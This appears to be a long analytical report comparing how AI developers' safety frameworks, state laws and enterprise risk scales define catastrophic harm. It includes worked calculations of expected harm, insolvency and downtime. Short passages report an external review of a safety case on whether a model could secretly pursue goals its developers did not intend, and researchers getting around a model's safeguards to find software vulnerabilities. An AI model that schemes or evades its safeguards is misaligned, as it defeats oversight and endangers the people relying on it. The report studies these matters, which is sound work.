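Anthropic used to have almost the same figures as OpenAI. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, which described a catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened without the model.

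Kasirzadeh objected that nobody had explained why the threshold wasn't 10,000 or 100,000 deaths, or why it was hundreds of billions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions. Choosing a figure involves placing a value on human life, and it wasn't clear who had given AI companies the authority to do that. A company could also argue for a higher number of deaths to get its own model into a lower risk class. Kasirzadeh wanted international working groups that included ethicists and economists as well as AI researchers to work out the reasons for a threshold and review it regularly.

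The objection was sound, and it also applies to the 50 casualties in the state laws. The developers' later revisions haven't answered it. Anthropic's current policy has no general figure, so there is no longer a number to justify, but outsiders also have less to check. OpenAI says it sets "a high bar" so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. That explains why its threshold is above 50, but not why it is in the thousands rather than the hundreds.

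xAI has changed its approach twice in less than a year. Its August 2025 figures were the same as those in the New York and California bills of that summer, except that xAI counted only deaths. In December, after California had enacted SB 53 with a lower casualty threshold, xAI (2025) quoted the statute's definition in full. The version of June 2026 drops the figures and takes much of its terminology from the EU's Code of Practice. xAI seems to have followed the legislation of the moment rather than any settled view of its own about how many deaths are catastrophic.

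### From harm to capability

However they define severe harm, most developers base their safety decisions on what their models can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes capability thresholds as the levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and require strong new safeguards. METR found such thresholds in nine of twelve policies, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*.

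The main advantage of defining severe harm by a model's capabilities is that a developer can test them before release. For example, it can check whether a model gives a novice correct instructions for making a nerve agent. It can't test how many people would die as a result, because that depends on how many groups try, whether the police catch them and how crowded the target is. If the developer waited to count the deaths, its safeguards would come too late to prevent them.

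A developer has to work backwards from a severe harm to the model capabilities that could cause it, as Google DeepMind describes doing in its framework. It identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then works out the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to do so, which it calls a "critical capability level". For chemical and biological weapons, one path might be a small group that has money for equipment but lacks an experienced chemist, so the developer would test whether a model could fill in for the chemist. Google DeepMind then runs "early warning evaluations" and sets an alert threshold somewhat below the critical level, so that it can respond before a model reaches that level.

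An outsider can't repeat this exercise without knowing what "severe" means, since a group that wants to poison 60 people needs less help than one that wants to poison 6,000. The choice of risk areas is also hard to check. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) noted that Google DeepMind attributed its choice to "early research" without describing a formal method, and the 2026 version uses the same phrase. Meta's earlier framework stated its starting point more explicitly. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta first defined catastrophic outcomes, then mapped the causal pathways to them and looked for threat scenarios that could be enough to produce each outcome.

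OpenAI's thresholds don't mention the size of the harm. In its Frontier Governance Framework, a model reaches the second of three tiers for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021 did. A model that can help with a larger attack can usually help with a smaller one, so the forty-fold gap between OpenAI's two definitions may make little practical difference in this area.

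Anthropic's thresholds also cover harms smaller than those in its general definition. The first covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that could have helped the Tokyo attackers might well cross it. Another threshold, for novel weapons, is more specific about scale. It refers to events with consequences comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19, which has caused more than 7 million confirmed deaths, about 140,000 times California's threshold.

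In xAI's December 2025 framework the connection to harm is much looser. xAI would accept a model's risk for release if the model answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry. That is easy to measure, but xAI doesn't explain how it relates to the risk of 51 casualties. Suppose a model answers a forbidden question 5% of the time, and an attacker rephrases the question 50 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one answer is:

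1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 92%

Real attempts are not independent, and xAI also uses filters and monitoring, so the true figure could be much lower. Still, a persistent attacker can have a high chance of success even when the answer rate on a test is low. The June 2026 version no longer includes the one-in-20 figure.

Some capability thresholds aren't tied to a particular harm. Anthropic has one for models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that appear to have helped double the pace of AI progress. If developers normally increase effective scale ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean an increase of about 81-fold, because two years' progress would fit into one. Anthropic is concerned that faster progress could bring all the other dangers sooner and leave less time to prepare, an effect that can't be expressed as a number of deaths.

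### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the most risk that a developer will accept, and it needs both a severity and a probability. OpenAI's "thousands of people" gives only a severity, so it is an incomplete risk tolerance.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

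The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Stelling and colleagues would have accepted measurable conditions stated in words instead of numbers, but many thresholds depended on terms such as "severe" and "acceptable" and gave no measurable condition in either form.

They also calculated that a company copying the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54% overall but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that includes risk tolerance. A developer can therefore improve its governance a good deal by adopting its rivals' practices, but it will find much less to adopt on how to set a limit for risk.

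These scores measure only what companies have written, so a developer with careful internal limits and a vague public document would score badly. The study also applies the standards of much older industries to a young one, and it predates the 2026 versions of several frameworks. The new versions would probably not score much better on this point, because the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI still don't combine a number of casualties with a probability.

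An explicit risk tolerance is useful mainly because it makes changes visible. If a developer raises its limit from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, anyone can see that it has accepted ten times the risk. The same change is hard to detect when a developer loosens its safeguards but still calls the risk "acceptable".

### Reviewers who had to supply their own definition

When a developer doesn't define severe harm, it is also hard for outsiders to check its conclusions. Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence) that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Six outside reviewers report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the safety case never defined severe harm.

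Google DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and said that society, not the company, should decide whether a particular harm is severe. The reviewers replied that without a consensus in society, the developer has to state what scale of harm its argument covers, because nobody can review a claim about an undefined property. They therefore used the literature to define severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

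The choice of death threshold changes what a developer has to prove in a safety case. It is easier to show that a model can't cause 1,000 deaths than that it can't cause 51. Even a convincing safety case based on the reviewers' definition might not settle whether the model poses a catastrophic risk under California law.

Google DeepMind is right that a company has no special authority to decide which harms are severe, but it could use a numerical threshold set by someone else, such as the one California has since enacted. Its April 2026 framework instead adds a lower category for weapons attacks, "significant but not severe" harm. The framework does not make clear whether an attack with 60 casualties would fall into this category or count as severe.

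### Expected harm as a common measure

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is an attempt to translate the companies' different wordings into one unit. For misuse, the paper estimates the expected harm from each kind of attack:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

It calculates this with and without AI, and takes the difference as the harm that AI adds. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage of the attack. Results from testing a model's capabilities can inform those chances.

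As an example with invented numbers, suppose that criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year on mid-sized hospitals, and that each success costs $5 million. To succeed, they must get into the network (40% chance), spread through it (25%) and disable the backups (20%).

0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 2% chance of success

1,000 × 2% × $5 million = $100 million per year without AI

A new model then makes the attackers better at spreading through networks, which raises their chance of success at that stage from 25% to 37.5% and their overall chance to 3%. The model also saves them time, so they make 1,500 attempts.

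1,500 × 3% × $5 million = $225 million per year with AI

The model adds $125 million of expected harm per year if anyone can use it through a public service. The paper then adjusts this estimate for how the developer releases the model. The added harm would fall to $25 million if limiting access to trusted customers cut the exposure to a fifth, and rise to $250 million if publishing the weights doubled the exposure.

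Someone who disagrees with the result can point to the number they doubt. But the evidence for these numbers varies greatly between fields. For cyberattacks, the paper finds the calculation workable, though its own values are illustrative. For biological weapons, it finds too little evidence to support any figure. For automated AI research, it proposes a threshold based on the pace of progress instead of expected harm.

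The comparison of companies' cyber thresholds also found that OpenAI's "High" level and Google DeepMind's only level describe roughly the same harm, so a common minimum threshold looks feasible. OpenAI's higher "Critical" level has no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Anthropic postponed setting a cyber threshold in an earlier version of its policy, then dropped the category in February 2026.

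One weakness of expected harm as a measure of catastrophe is that it treats many small losses and one enormous loss alike. Suppose a second model adds no ransomware but creates a one-in-2,000 chance per year of a power grid attack that costs $200 billion. Its added expected harm is $100 million a year, less than the first model's $125 million. No single ransomware attack costs more than $5 million, but the grid attack would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It could also meet California's definition if the model acted without human oversight and enough of the loss was property damage.

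Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which could describe a model that enables many small attacks or one that enables a single large attack on a power grid. Enough small attacks would cross the threshold if "severe scale" means the yearly total, but only the grid attack could cross it if the phrase means the size of each event. Developers who wanted a common threshold would have to choose between these readings, perhaps by counting only the expected harm from events above a fixed size.

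### The case for flexibility

Anthropic argues that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will be enough. Its policy therefore recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety rather than follow a fixed list of measures. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good argument, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to judge the arguments of all relevant developers. Google DeepMind also expects some subjective analysis because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing.

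This is a good reason to leave the tests and safeguards open, but not the definition of severe harm. A developer can decide whether 500 deaths would be severe without better tests of AI models. It could set the level of harm it wants to prevent and still revise its methods every few months.

Legal caution may partly explain why developers use terms like "acceptable" rather than figures like "one in 10,000". SB 53 penalizes a large frontier developer for failing to follow its own framework, so each precise commitment adds another way to break the law.

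Competition is another reason. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, notes that Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

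Google DeepMind considers competitors' models when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It reasons that releasing a model probably adds little risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public. Even if that is true of each release, the combined result can be bad. For example, three developers could each release a model that helps with cyberattacks and argue that it adds little risk because the other two exist. Stelling and colleagues warn that such comparisons could let standards weaken across the industry.

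### Complying with a lower legal threshold

SB 53 doesn't limit how much risk a developer may accept, so a developer can use a much higher threshold than the law's for its own decisions, as long as it also assesses and discloses the smaller harms the law covers.

Anthropic and OpenAI use separate documents for their voluntary policies and their legal obligations. Anthropic reserves its Responsible Scaling Policy for the risks it considers most important and addresses statutory thresholds elsewhere. Its compliance framework for California's SB 53 covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy had dropped the threshold, so the law has led Anthropic to describe its safeguards against a risk that its own policy treats less formally. OpenAI likewise explains that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently from its legal document. xAI's December 2025 framework covered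 catastrophic risk as California defines it, along with other risks, in a single document.

OpenAI's summary of the legal threshold mistakenly mentions only fatalities (more than 50), whereas the state laws also count serious injuries. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would meet California's definition but not OpenAI's summary of it. The error probably has no legal effect, because OpenAI also commits to covering catastrophic risks as the statute defines them, and it gives the 50 fatalities only as an example of severe harm. But an employee who relied on the summary alone could wrongly leave out a risk.

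A model that falls below a developer's capability thresholds for serious weapons may still pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense. In OpenAI's lowest tier for chemical and biological weapons, a model may lower barriers for experts and give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. A trained chemist with that help might be able to injure 60 people. The model would stay in the lowest tier, but the risk could meet the legal definition if the help was "expert-level" and the harm foreseeable.

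Google DeepMind may consider a risk acceptable because other companies' models offer the same help, but that is no defense under SB 53. A large developer would still have to assess the risk.

OpenAI's internal response plan defines safety incidents broadly, and staff then check whether each incident meets the criteria for reporting under the relevant laws. This order makes sense when the legal threshold is lower than the company's own threshold for severe harm, because staff who looked only for severe harm would miss reportable incidents.

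AB 1 would lower California's threshold to one death or serious injury. OpenAI's own threshold for the number of people harmed, now 40 times the law's, would then be 2,000 times as high. Tiers designed around mass-casualty weapons would be a poor guide to legal risk, because a model far below them could still help to kill one person.

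## When a loss is catastrophic for a company: being unable to pay staff

Companies usually assess threats to their own business through enterprise risk management. Managers list the risks, score each one and rank them, so that the board can deal with the worst first. Frontier developers and deploying companies both do this. The scores measure damage to the company's own objectives, so an event that nobody outside the company would notice can get the top score.

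### How companies score severity

Much of the guidance on scoring comes from COSO, a joint initiative of five American accounting, auditing and finance associations. *Risk Assessment in Practice* (Curtis and Carey, 2012), a paper that COSO commissioned, offers a sample scale with five levels of impact: incidental, minor, moderate, major and extreme. An event is extreme if it meets any one of several criteria, including a large financial loss, a game-changing loss of market share, the imprisonment of the company's leaders, and significant injuries or deaths among employees or outsiders. The departure of several senior leaders also counts as extreme, the same score as a fatal accident.

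Curtis and Carey write the financial threshold as "$X million" because each company has to fill in its own figure. They note that companies typically measure financial impact by the gain or loss itself, by earnings, or by capital.

Organizations define a catastrophic loss very differently. The *Impact Table* from the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance that promotes workers' rights, sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at a cost of $10,000. The *Risk criteria examples* (2021) from the Victorian Managed Insurance Authority, an Australian state insurer, starts its top level at 5 million Australian dollars. The University of Massachusetts' *FY26 Consequence Rating Scale* uses 5% of revenue. The *Risk Matrix* from NYSAC, the association of New York's counties, gives no figure and describes a catastrophe as damage "too severe to continue business".

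| Scale | Levels | Top level | Money | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical Trading Initiative | 5 | catastrophic | more than $10,000 | multiple deaths, or irreversible effects on multiple people |
| Victorian Managed Insurance Authority | 5 | severe | more than A$5 million, or a budget increase above 20% | one death or severe irreversible disability |
| University of Massachusetts | 4 | high | more than 5% of revenue, about $215 million | one death or permanent disability |
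| NYSAC | 6 | catastrophic | too much to continue business | no criterion |

The highest dollar figure in the table is 21,500 times the lowest. The organizations' size explains much of that gap, but not every difference. The University of Illinois System's *Risk Score Card* starts its top level at $50 million, less than a quarter of the Massachusetts figure, although both are large public university systems.

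Some scales rate losses by what the organization can afford. In Massachusetts, an event gets the top rating if the university would have to draw on its stabilization fund or a line of credit. The New Zealand government's *Assess the impacts of risks happening* includes in its top level any impact that an agency can't manage without more government money. Unlike a fixed figure, these criteria don't need regular updating as an organization grows or shrinks.

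A company can rank a risk among its most serious even if that risk doesn't threaten its survival. dsm-firmenich's *Integrated Annual Report 2025* calls a risk a "top risk" if it could reduce EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) by about €45 million over three years, or if it has a major non-financial impact. That loss averages about €15 million a year, which matters to investors, but a nutrition and fragrance company of dsm-firmenich's size could lose that much every year and still pay its staff.

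Glencore's *Catastrophic hazard management* combines harm to the public and harm to the company in one definition. The mining company uses a five-point scale that ends in "catastrophic", and defines catastrophic hazards as those that could cause widespread loss of life, significant environmental harm, or major reputational or financial damage. In mining, these harms often occur together, as when a waste dam collapses onto a town. A deploying company whose ordering software fails may suffer only financial damage.

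A company that deploys AI can also give a low score to serious harm that falls on other people. The University of Edinburgh's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a set of lecture slides, works through the AI risks of a law firm as a teaching exercise. It rates false statements in legal work high for both likelihood and severity, so the firm stops using AI for that work. It rates discrimination in jury selection low for both, so the firm accepts the risk. A defendant who faces a biased jury might lose years of freedom, but the low severity rating makes sense if the scale measures only what the firm stands to lose.

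### Rare events in a risk matrix

Companies usually combine severity with likelihood in a matrix, which can rank a fatal event far down the list. On the Victorian Managed Insurance Authority's matrix, a severe event that is "rare" rates low, while a moderate event that is "likely" rates high. Managers tolerate low risks and handle them through routine procedures. NYSAC's matrix gives a catastrophe with less than a 1% chance a "moderate" rating, the same as a minor event with a 10% to 70% chance.

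This is a sensible way to rank losses that a company can recover from, because over many years the small frequent ones may cost as much as the large rare one. It works badly for a loss that ends the business, since there are no later years over which to average the costs. The problem grows if managers look at each risk separately. Suppose a company faces ten independent threats to its survival, each with a 0.9% chance per year. The chance that at least one of them happens in a given year is:

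1 − 0.991^10 ≈ 8.6%

All ten risks would rate as moderate on NYSAC's matrix, yet the company would have roughly a one-in-twelve chance of failing each year. Curtis and Carey recommend a separate step for assessing how risks interact, which would at least involve considering the ten together.

The Victorian Managed Insurance Authority's sample scale also defines likelihood by the strength of a company's controls. A risk is "rare" if all its controls are strong and have no gaps. Managers who trust the safeguards on an AI agent too much would therefore rate its failure as rare, and the matrix would show little cause for concern.

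### Lost function and loss of life in FIPS 199

Under a US government standard, either lost function or harm to people can lead to the top impact rating. *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2004, requires federal agencies to rate the potential impact of three kinds of security failure as low, moderate or high. These are disclosing information without permission (a loss of confidentiality), improperly changing or destroying it (a loss of integrity), and cutting off access to it (a loss of availability).

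The impact is high if the loss could be expected to have a "severe or catastrophic adverse effect" on the organization's operations, its assets or individuals. NIST gives four examples of such an effect:

- The organization can't perform one or more of its primary functions.
- Its assets suffer major damage.
- It suffers a major financial loss.
- People suffer severe or catastrophic harm involving death or serious life-threatening injuries.

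Any one of the four is enough. If a distributor used this standard, a month-long failure of its AI ordering system would have a high impact on availability, because taking orders is a primary function. A flaw that killed one patient would also have a high impact, although California's current definition requires more than 50 casualties. FIPS 199 doesn't separate "severe" from "catastrophic", and it gives no amount for a "major" financial loss. Agencies must judge that in the context of their own organization and the national interest.

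The rating also leaves out probability, so a catastrophe keeps its high impact rating even if it is unlikely. An agency combines the rating with information about threats and vulnerabilities to assess the risk.

A system takes the highest rating of any information it holds. In one of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system holds both sensor data and routine administrative records. A loss of integrity or availability would have a high impact for the sensor data and a low impact for the records, so the whole system rates high on both integrity and availability. The same rule would suit AI agents, which often have access to many kinds of data. An agent that can open both the cafeteria menu and the payroll file should get the payroll file's rating. Companies that run critical infrastructure may use the NIST standard but don't have to.

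### Appetite, tolerance and capacity

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk an organization wants to take in pursuit of its goals. The *Risk Management Framework* (2022) of New Zealand's University of Canterbury is typical. It sets a high appetite for risk in strategic growth, innovative teaching and research, and a low appetite where students or staff are likely to come to harm.

A company's risk tolerance expresses its risk appetite as limits that managers can check. For frontier developers, the term meant the most risk they will accept from their models, but in enterprise risk management, a company usually sets a tolerance for each activity. For example, a retailer with a high risk appetite for AI might let purchasing agents spend up to $50,000 without approval and accept errors costing up to $1 million a year.

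Risk capacity is the largest loss a company can absorb and still meet its obligations. The board chooses the company's risk appetite and tolerance, but capacity depends on cash, credit and what the company owes. Approving a bold AI strategy doesn't increase the loss the company can survive. If the company's tolerance is higher than its capacity, it can go out of business while staying within its own limits.

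### A distributor with two months of money

Suppose the distributor has $9 million in cash and can borrow another $3 million from its bank. It spends $6 million a month, of which $4 million is wages. Then its AI ordering system fails and receipts stop. The money lasts:

($9 million + $3 million) ÷ $6 million per month = 2 months

At the end of the second month, the distributor has paid everyone but has no money left, so it will miss the next payroll. If the bank withdraws the unused credit when it hears about the failure, as many loan agreements allow, the money lasts only a month and a half. The distributor could make the money last three months by paying only wages, but suppliers and landlords are unlikely to wait that long.

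A single large loss could have the same effect while the ordering system still works. Suppose a purchasing agent mistakenly orders $12 million of perishable food that nobody wants. Paying for it takes all the cash and all the credit. The distributor can then pay wages only out of new receipts, so one large customer who pays late is enough to make it miss payroll. Unless somebody lends it more money or customers pay very promptly, the loss is fatal. Compared with California's threshold for property damage, it is tiny:

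$12 million ÷ $1 billion = 1.2%

The distributor's risk capacity is at most $12 million. A loss of $8 million would leave $4 million, enough for one month's wages but not the other bills, so a month's delay in receipts would then put the company out of business. The law's threshold would also not apply to this loss, however large, because buying unwanted food is not one of the kinds of conduct the law lists.

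A $12 million loss is catastrophic on the Ethical Trading Initiative's scale and severe on the Victorian Managed Insurance Authority's. The University of Illinois would place it only at the third of five levels, and Massachusetts would rate it "low". A company that copied its thresholds from a much larger organization could rate a loss as low even if it would close the company down.

A large company could lose many times the legal threshold without being threatened by the loss. If frontier developers adopted the Massachusetts criterion of 5% of revenue, a developer with $500 million in revenue would reach its top level at a loss of $25 million, and one with $20 billion would reach it at $1 billion, which is California's threshold. Google's annual revenue is more than $300 billion, so its top level would start above $15 billion, more than 15 times California's threshold.

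### Why missed payroll marks the line

Companies can delay most of their bills. A supplier may accept payment a few weeks late, and a landlord may agree to a new schedule. But wages are due on fixed dates, and employees have their own rent to pay. After one missed payday, many will start looking for other jobs, and the employees the company most needs are often the first to find them. With fewer staff, the company fills fewer orders, so it has even less money by the next payday.

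Unpaid wages can also create new debts. Under US federal law, workers who didn't receive the minimum wage or overtime they were due can usually claim the same amount again in damages. Courts can also hold managers who control pay personally liable. In California, an employer that willfully withholds a departing employee's final wages can owe up to 30 more days of pay, which is $6,000 for someone who earned $200 a day.

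The speed of a loss matters almost as much as its size. Curtis and Carey suggest scoring how quickly an event would affect a company, from instantly to more than a year later. If the distributor lost $12 million gradually over a year, it would have time to cut spending, sell a building or find an investor. If it lost the same amount overnight, it might have only a few days to find the money for wages.

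A missed payroll is hard to hide or dispute because every employee knows whether the money arrived. This makes it a clearer test of failure than whether a loss is "major", which managers can argue over for weeks, but it is still imperfect. A bank error can delay wages by a day at a healthy company, and a struggling company can keep paying its staff for months by not paying its taxes or suppliers.

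### Going concern and insolvency

Accountants make a related judgment about whether a company is a going concern, meaning it will stay in business for the foreseeable future. Under US rules, managers must consider whether the company will probably be unable to pay its debts as they fall due in the year after it issues its accounts. If so, and they have no plan that would probably solve the problem, they must disclose "substantial doubt" about its future.

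A forecast that the distributor's receipts would stay at zero for three months would raise substantial doubt, because its money runs out after two. A signed loan agreement might remove the doubt, but a hope of finding a lender would not. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, the test includes a time limit and a rough level of probability, although "probable" is not a percentage.

Large listed companies in Britain also publish viability statements, in which directors assess the company's prospects over a longer period. The FRC, Britain's accounting regulator, found that these statements had led boards to think harder about long-term resilience, but that the published versions often did not reflect those discussions. Outsiders may therefore learn little from them about how large a loss a company could survive.

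A company can run out of cash without owing more than it owns. Charitable Allies' *Navigating University Insolvency*, which is about American nonprofits, describes the two tests for insolvency that courts most often use. The balance sheet test compares what an organization owns with what it owes, and the cash flow test checks whether it can pay its debts as they come due. An endowment doesn't count as an asset in the balance sheet test, so a university with a large one can be closer to insolvency than it looks.

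Suppose the distributor owns a warehouse worth $30 million and has $20 million in long-term loans. It owns more than it owes, but selling the warehouse might take six months, which is too late to pay Friday's wages. Another company might have $35 million in assets and a $40 million debt, but if the debt isn't due for five years, the company could pay its staff every month until then and might recover.

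Another test some courts apply is whether a transaction left the organization with "unreasonably small capital". Buying $12 million of unwanted food could put the distributor in that position before it missed a payment.

The cash flow test is closest to the payroll standard. A sudden AI failure is also most likely to trigger this test, because a failed ordering or billing system stops money from coming in long before it affects the value of assets such as a warehouse.

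### Three payroll crises

AI did not cause any of the following three crises, but each one shows how companies run out of money for wages.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, the day after customers tried to withdraw $42 billion. Deposit insurance covered only $250,000 per customer, and many technology startups kept far more than that at the bank. The startup investor Y Combinator petitioned the government for help. It reported that a third of its startups with money at the bank had no other account, and inferred that more than 10,000 small businesses and startups would miss payroll within 30 days.

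That estimate came from someone asking for a rescue, who extrapolated from one investor's companies to thousands of others. Nobody found out whether it was right, because the government guaranteed all deposits on March 12 and customers had access to their money the next day.

Most of these startups had done nothing wrong and lost nothing in the end, but for a weekend they couldn't count on their own cash. Risk capacity depends on where the money is as well as how much there is. If the distributor had kept its $9 million and its credit line at the same bank and that bank had failed, its capacity would have fallen from $12 million to the insured $250,000, less than two days of wages.

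In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that connects American health providers with insurers and processes their claims. *The Non-Insurable Risk* (Yee-Sobraques, 2025) reports that small providers faced insolvency and that UnitedHealth supplied about $6 billion in emergency funds and advance payments. In an informal survey by the American Medical Association that spring, 31% of responding practices said they had been unable to make payroll, and 55% said they had used personal money to cover expenses. Practices in trouble had more reason to respond, so the true shares were probably lower.

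UnitedHealth put its own costs from the attack at about $3.1 billion for 2024. That is more than three times California's threshold for property damage, although much of it wasn't damage to property. The group could easily afford the loss, which was less than 1% of its revenue of roughly $400 billion, but medical practices whose own computers still worked ran out of cash. A risk assessment that considered only attacks on a practice's own systems would have missed this danger.

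KNP, a British haulage group whose oldest business dated from 1865, had about 500 trucks when it was hit by ransomware in June 2023. It went into administration, a British insolvency procedure, that September, and about 730 people lost their jobs. The administrators said damage to key systems and financial information had kept the company from getting urgent investment. They also cited difficult market conditions, so the company may already have been weak before the attack.

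KNP lost its financial records as well as business. Lenders have little reason to fund a company when they can't see what it earns and owes, so the attack increased KNP's need for money and made it harder to borrow. The distributor could face the same problem if the AI system that handled its orders also kept its accounts.

### Cases involving AI

AI has played a part in some large company losses since 2024. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Arup said its financial stability was unaffected, but the loss was more than twice the distributor's risk capacity, so the same fraud could have destroyed a smaller company.

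Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, collapsed in May 2025 after overstating its sales. A lender took $37 million from its accounts, leaving about $5 million, and the company reportedly couldn't make payroll. That fits the definition of a company-level catastrophe, but the company failed because of its finances, not because an AI system malfunctioned.

AI can also harm a company by competing with it. Chegg, which sells homework help to students, cut about 45% of its workforce in October 2025 and blamed AI and a loss of traffic from Google. This kind of loss builds up over years, so managers have time to lay people off before the money runs out, and the company may shrink drastically without missing payroll.

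The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest of these cases where AI systems did the damage themselves. The damage was small, but a similar attack on a company's billing system could have stopped its incoming payments. The distributor would then have had two months to restore them.

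## When an outage is catastrophic for a company: prolonged downtime

The estimate that the distributor would run out of money in two months is based on a constant loss of $0.2 million a day while its ordering system is down. Daily losses usually grow as an outage goes on, so the money runs out sooner. Companies estimate how much sooner with a business impact analysis. ISO 22301, the international standard for business continuity, requires this analysis from any organization that adopts it.

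### Business impact analysis

Managers start by listing the company's activities, such as taking orders, sending invoices and forecasting demand. For each one, they estimate how much damage a stoppage would do after an hour, a day and a week. The damage can include injuries, breaches of law and lost reputation as well as lost money. Managers have to choose in advance which types of damage to count so that they can compare activities.

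Continuity planners decide when the damage from each stoppage would become unacceptable to the company. That point is the maximum tolerable downtime, which ISO 22301 calls the maximum tolerable period of disruption. Under the standard, each company decides what counts as unacceptable. For avoiding a company-level catastrophe, the sensible limit is the point after which the company could no longer recover.

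The recovery time objective is the target time for getting an activity running again, at least at a basic level. It has to be shorter than the maximum tolerable downtime, because repairs overrun and staff need time to clear the backlog. The recovery point objective limits how much recent data the company can lose. If it is one hour, the company must copy its records at least every hour so that it can restore them as they stood no more than an hour before the failure.

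Managers also list what each activity depends on, including suppliers. An AI ordering system might need a developer's model, a cloud platform, an internet connection and a stock database, and losing any of them could stop it.

The distributor's analysis might look like this, with invented figures:

| Activity | Loss in first hour | First day | First week | Maximum tolerable downtime | Recovery time objective | Recovery point objective |
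|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking orders | $8,000 | $0.2 million | $2.6 million | 16 days | 5 days | 1 hour |
| Sending invoices | none | $10,000 | $0.3 million | 25 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| Forecasting demand | none | none | $50,000 | 60 days | 30 days | 1 week |

### How 60 days become 26

Most customers wait for the first three days without the ordering system, because they have stock on their shelves and expect the system to come back. During those days the distributor loses only its ordinary running costs of $0.2 million a day.

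From the fourth day, supermarkets charge penalties for late deliveries ($0.1 million a day) and customers who have gone elsewhere want their deposits back (another $0.1 million). The distributor also pays for emergency repairs and temporary staff to answer the phones ($0.1 million). It now loses $0.5 million a day, and its $12 million lasts:

3 days × $0.2 million = $0.6 million

($12 million − $0.6 million) ÷ $0.5 million per day ≈ 23 days

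3 + 23 = 26 days

A company with enough money for two months can therefore miss payroll after a month offline. If the bank withdrew the unused $3 million of credit, the money would run out around day 20.

The maximum tolerable downtime is shorter than even 26 days, because losses continue after the system is running again. Some customers have signed with a competitor, and those who come back may take weeks to pay. If the distributor loses $0.3 million a day for 15 days after the restart, it needs to reserve $4.5 million for those losses. That leaves $7.5 million for the outage itself, enough for 16 days.

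Multiplying the first day's loss by 30 will usually underestimate the loss from a month-long outage. But losses don't always speed up as an outage continues. Some sales are only postponed, a water utility's customers can't easily leave, and a company that can't sell its stock can stop buying more.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

The distributor's analysis treats orders, invoices and forecasts as separate activities, but one AI model may handle all three. If that model becomes unavailable, all three stop at once, and the separate estimates are too optimistic because the staff who were supposed to cover for one activity have to cover for three.

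A model can become unavailable very quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and three days later the US government issued the export control order that barred foreign nationals from using it. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately, and because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report in which Amazon researchers got around the model's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Customers had not caused the order and had no chance to prepare for losing access.

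Willison (2026), a software developer, ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute. The model stopped working at 9:59 p.m. Eastern, less than five hours after the order arrived. 9to5Mac and Every, a newsletter company that uses the model, both reported that it came back on July 1 at 3:30 p.m. The outage lasted 18 days and about 17 and a half hours, somewhat longer than the two weeks given in the headline *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

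Customers who bought access through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms may have waited longer than others, since on June 30 Anthropic promised only to restore their access "as quickly as possible". The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. The government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it again from June 26.

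Customers mostly reported inconvenience:

- GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, and apologized for the disruption. Anthropic's other models remained available there.
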